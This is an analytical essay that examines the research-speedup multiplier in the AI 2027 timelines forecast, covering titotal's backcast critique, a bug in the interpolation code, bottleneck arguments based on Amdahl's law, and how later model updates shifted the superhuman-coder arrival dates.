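The first method starts in the present, with an m₀ of about 1.1, based on Jurkovic's guess that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. The second method starts at RE-Bench saturation, with an m₀ of about 1.17, based on his range of 5 to 60% for that point. Lifland's median for m_f is 8.5, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40, and Jurkovic's is 5.5, with an interval of 2 to 20.

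On Lifland's median path through the second method, the total rate rises from about 1.09 at saturation to 4.75 when the superhuman coder arrives.

### Running the formula backwards

titotal tested the formula by running the first method into the past. This is a fair test, because a 2024-month is as meaningful in 2022 as in 2027. If AI tools have added 3 to 30%, research in 2022 should have been only slightly slower than in 2025. With Jurkovic's median inputs, the total rate in 2022 instead comes out at around 0.6.

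titotal wrote that this makes present progress 66% faster than in 2022. That doesn't follow from the rounded figures he gives, 1.1 and 0.6, which make it 83% faster. The conflict with Jurkovic's estimate is large either way, and it is worse for algorithmic progress alone. Since the computing half is fixed at 1, a total rate of 0.6 requires a v of only 0.2. AI tools would then have made algorithmic progress more than five times faster since 2022.

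titotal's explanation was that starting the multiplier at 1.1 does nothing to ensure that it was 1 a few years earlier. He estimated that a curve of this shape could pass through both values only if m_f were about 1.17, which is barely a speedup at all.

One commenter on his review found the backcast strange, because researchers don't use an AI that is too weak to help them, so their speed can't fall below their unaided speed. But this objection counts against the formula, which lets v fall towards zero. Another commenter suggested fixing the formula by keeping the human contribution constant and letting only AI's contribution grow exponentially.

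### The interpolation bug

When Lifland replied in June 2025, he and Kokotajlo hadn't yet looked closely at this part of the review. He said only that the size of the speedup seemed reasonable intuitively. By December they had traced the bad backcast to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the multiplier minus one:

v = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m_f − 1) / (m₀ − 1))^(p / p_f)

This is essentially the commenter's fix. It reflects Lifland's intuition that doubling AI's contribution is about equally hard at any level, such as from 5% to 10% or from 50% to 100%. The code supports what he says he intended, since it stores each multiplier with 1 already subtracted. But it adds the 1 back before interpolating, when it should add it afterwards.

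Both formulas start at m₀ and end at m_f, but they differ a lot in between. If m₀ is 1.1 and m_f is 8.5, the halfway value is 3.06 with the formula as coded and 1.87 with the intended one.

To check the repaired version, the group collected estimates of past multipliers from six people, including Lifland, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic. The new backcast roughly matches their average, so the formula now agrees with what the forecasters believe about the past. That doesn't show the formula is right, because none of the six estimates is a measurement. The repair also made the first method's superexponential curve fit METR's time-horizon data much better, but made the exponential curve fit worse. Lifland and his colleagues admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since they hadn't run a backcast before publishing.

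They also found a problem with the 1.1 figure, which compares the speed of research with AI tools to the speed without them. The simulation applied it on top of the 2024 rate, which already included a speedup of perhaps 3 to 8% from AI.

The second method's 1.17 may contain the same mistake. Lifland and Jurkovic define it relative to 2024, which is the right baseline. But Jurkovic reasons that agents able to saturate RE-Bench will be about twice as useful as the AI of 2024, and doubling his 3 to 30% gives 6 to 60%, almost exactly the interval he used. That interval would again measure the speedup relative to having no AI. Relative to 2024, the speedup at saturation would be about 9% instead of 17%.

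### The second method in calendar time

According to the December correction note in the forecast's write-up, the bug moved the median arrival date by about nine months. The note appears in the chapter on the second method, but the group's longer response shows that this figure applies to the first.

A rough calculation gives the effect on the second method. It uses Lifland's medians and isn't the forecasters' own. His time-horizon step and six gaps add up to 42.5 2024-months. Dividing each small amount of progress by the total rate at that point, and adding up the results, gives the calendar time:

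calendar time = ∫ 2 / (1 + v) dp, from p = 0 to p = p_f

| AI's help with research | Calendar months, ignoring the later slowdown | Calendar months, including it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 67 |
| Formula as coded | 22 | 25 |
| Formula as intended | 26 | 32 |

The last column includes the slowdown that the forecast assumes from 2028 and puts saturation at the start of 2027, about Lifland's median. During the slowdown, the simulation replaces v with the geometric mean of v/2 and v − 0.5. The v/2 term assumes that AI multiplies a human effort that has halved, and the v − 0.5 term assumes that AI's contribution is independent of the humans.

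The bug therefore makes the forecast date for the superhuman coder about four months too early, or six to seven months too early with the slowdown. The calculation should be roughly right, because 25 months from the start of 2027 is early 2029 and Lifland's published median was December 2028. Also correcting the baseline at saturation would add about two months.

The final multiplier, m_f, matters more than either mistake. Across Lifland's interval for m_f, the intended formula gives between 20 months (at m_f = 40) and 33 months (at m_f = 2.5), before any slowdown.

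### Switching the speedups off

titotal also ran the original second method with Lifland's inputs and no speedups, and the median arrival date moved four years later. He warned that this is easy to miss on a graph, because the most likely year hardly changes.

A LessWrong commenter ran a similar test and found a smaller effect. They had guessed in advance that the speedups would bring the superhuman coder about 1.5 times sooner, moving Lifland's median from about the start of 2031 to the start of 2029. When they ran the code without speedups, the median was March 2031, a little over two years later than the published one.

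Neither titotal nor the commenter listed the settings behind their result, so it isn't clear why the results differ, but the slowdown may be one reason. In the table above, removing AI's help adds about 20 months without the slowdown and about 42 months with it, because most of the remaining work then falls in the slow years after 2028. titotal's result of four years is close to the larger figure, and the commenter's is closer to the smaller one.

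The disputed assumptions about the time-horizon trend may matter less in the second method, but on either result, that method depends heavily on the assumed speedups. They matter far more than the choice between exponential and superexponential growth, which moves the time-horizon step by about three months.

Peter Johnson, another critic who examined the code, worried that the forecasters had counted some of the evidence twice. They cited the recent acceleration in METR's trend as a reason to expect superexponential growth, and they separately assumed that AI was already speeding up research. If AI's help caused some of the acceleration, the same data can't fully support both assumptions. Lifland considered them separate effects, and they could be. But the objection partly applies to the second method too, where the forecasters shortened the doubling time at saturation partly because of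 possible superexponential growth and then also applied the multiplier.

### Work that AI doesn't speed up

Critics have also questioned whether an AI that only codes could produce a multiplier as high as 8.5. Their argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for what happens when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 30 times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.9 times faster. To reach Jurkovic's overall speedup of 5.5, coding would have to take up 85% of the time, and to reach Lifland's 8.5, 91%.

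A commenter made the same argument under a 2026 post by Thomas Kwa of METR about how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. The commenter calculated that if half of the work isn't coding, and coding is useful only in fixed proportion to the rest, then output would at most double even if coding took no time.

The strict version of the law is too pessimistic, since researchers can change what they do when code becomes easy to produce. They might try more ideas in small experiments, or write much more efficient training code. The definition of a superhuman coder also includes thousands of fast copies, and Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first one to be at least as good as the median researcher at choosing experiments. Such an AI would speed up some of the remaining work too.

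Computing power is harder to get around, because experiments need it however quickly someone writes the code. The forecasters considered this at saturation, suggesting that a 50% gain in productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%. After that point, the original simulation has no explicit limit of this kind. Its total rate includes a fixed computing term, but that term represents growth in the computing power used to train AI and doesn't stop algorithmic progress from accelerating. If bottlenecks kept the multiplier from rising above 2, the 42.5 months of progress Lifland estimates, measured at the 2024 pace, would take about 35 calendar months instead of 26, before accounting for any slowdown.

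### The May 2025 update

Lifland's update moved the second method's median from December 2028 to March 2030. He credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes, and estimated the effect of each one separately:

| Change | Effect on the second method's median |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | 8 months later |
| New forecast of growth in the research workforce | 4 months later |
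| New forecast of growth in computing power | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about the share of progress that comes from software | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast superexponential growth accelerates | 1 month later |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer time horizons | 1 month earlier |
| Software's starting share raised from 50 to 55% | 3 months earlier |

These add up to 13 months rather than 15 because the changes interact and each estimate has a sampling error of a month or two.

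The largest change in the update corrects a conceptual mistake. In the original model, an AI that doubles research output makes algorithms improve twice as fast for as long as it is in use. But discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. In the updated model, each doubling of the total research effort so far brings the same amount of progress, so a constant boost from AI has a diminishing effect.

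titotal acknowledged that the update improved some things, but he objected to how Lifland had presented it. It added labour pools and a stock of past research to the calculation, and at the time the write-up didn't list, explain or justify most of the new equations and parameters. titotal therefore declined to examine them in detail. The old speedup formula was still part of the code, and so was its bug, which the group found only months later.

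### Later models and measurements

The replacement model the group published in December 2025 has much weaker early speedups. In the group's comparison, which uses Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth for both, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 under the first method and in December 2031 under the new model. About two years of that five-year difference come from AI speeding up research less before that point, partly because of diminishing returns and partly because the multipliers are lower. The bug explains only about half of the difference in multipliers. Another year comes from treating computing power for experiments as an input to research, which responds to the worry about bottlenecks.

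In 2026 the group moved further away from time horizons. Its update for the second quarter gives the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes engineers at coding. The simplest version assumes uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace, the same kind of growth the 2025 code was supposed to have. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can take over coding. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take just over four doublings, or about 21 months.

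The evidence for the present uplift is poor. Kokotajlo drew on a METR study that found an uplift factor of 1.04 to 1.2 and a survey of Anthropic staff whose answers averaged 4. The METR figure is probably an underestimate, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, on the other hand, may well overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in the report was weak evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research, which is the period the forecast's multiplier covers.

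Coding uplift also differs from the progress multiplier, since engineers can code four times faster without algorithms improving four times faster. The pace at which a company's models improve would be a better comparison. It corresponds roughly to the forecast's total rate because both include the effect of computing power.

If that pace doubled from its 2024 level, and AI accounted for between half and all of the increase, the algorithmic multiplier would be between 2 and 3. On Lifland's median path, the repaired formula doesn't reach 2 until about 16 months after RE-Bench saturation, or 3 until about 21 months after. A doubling before saturation would therefore mean that AI had sped up algorithmic progress earlier than the forecast assumed.
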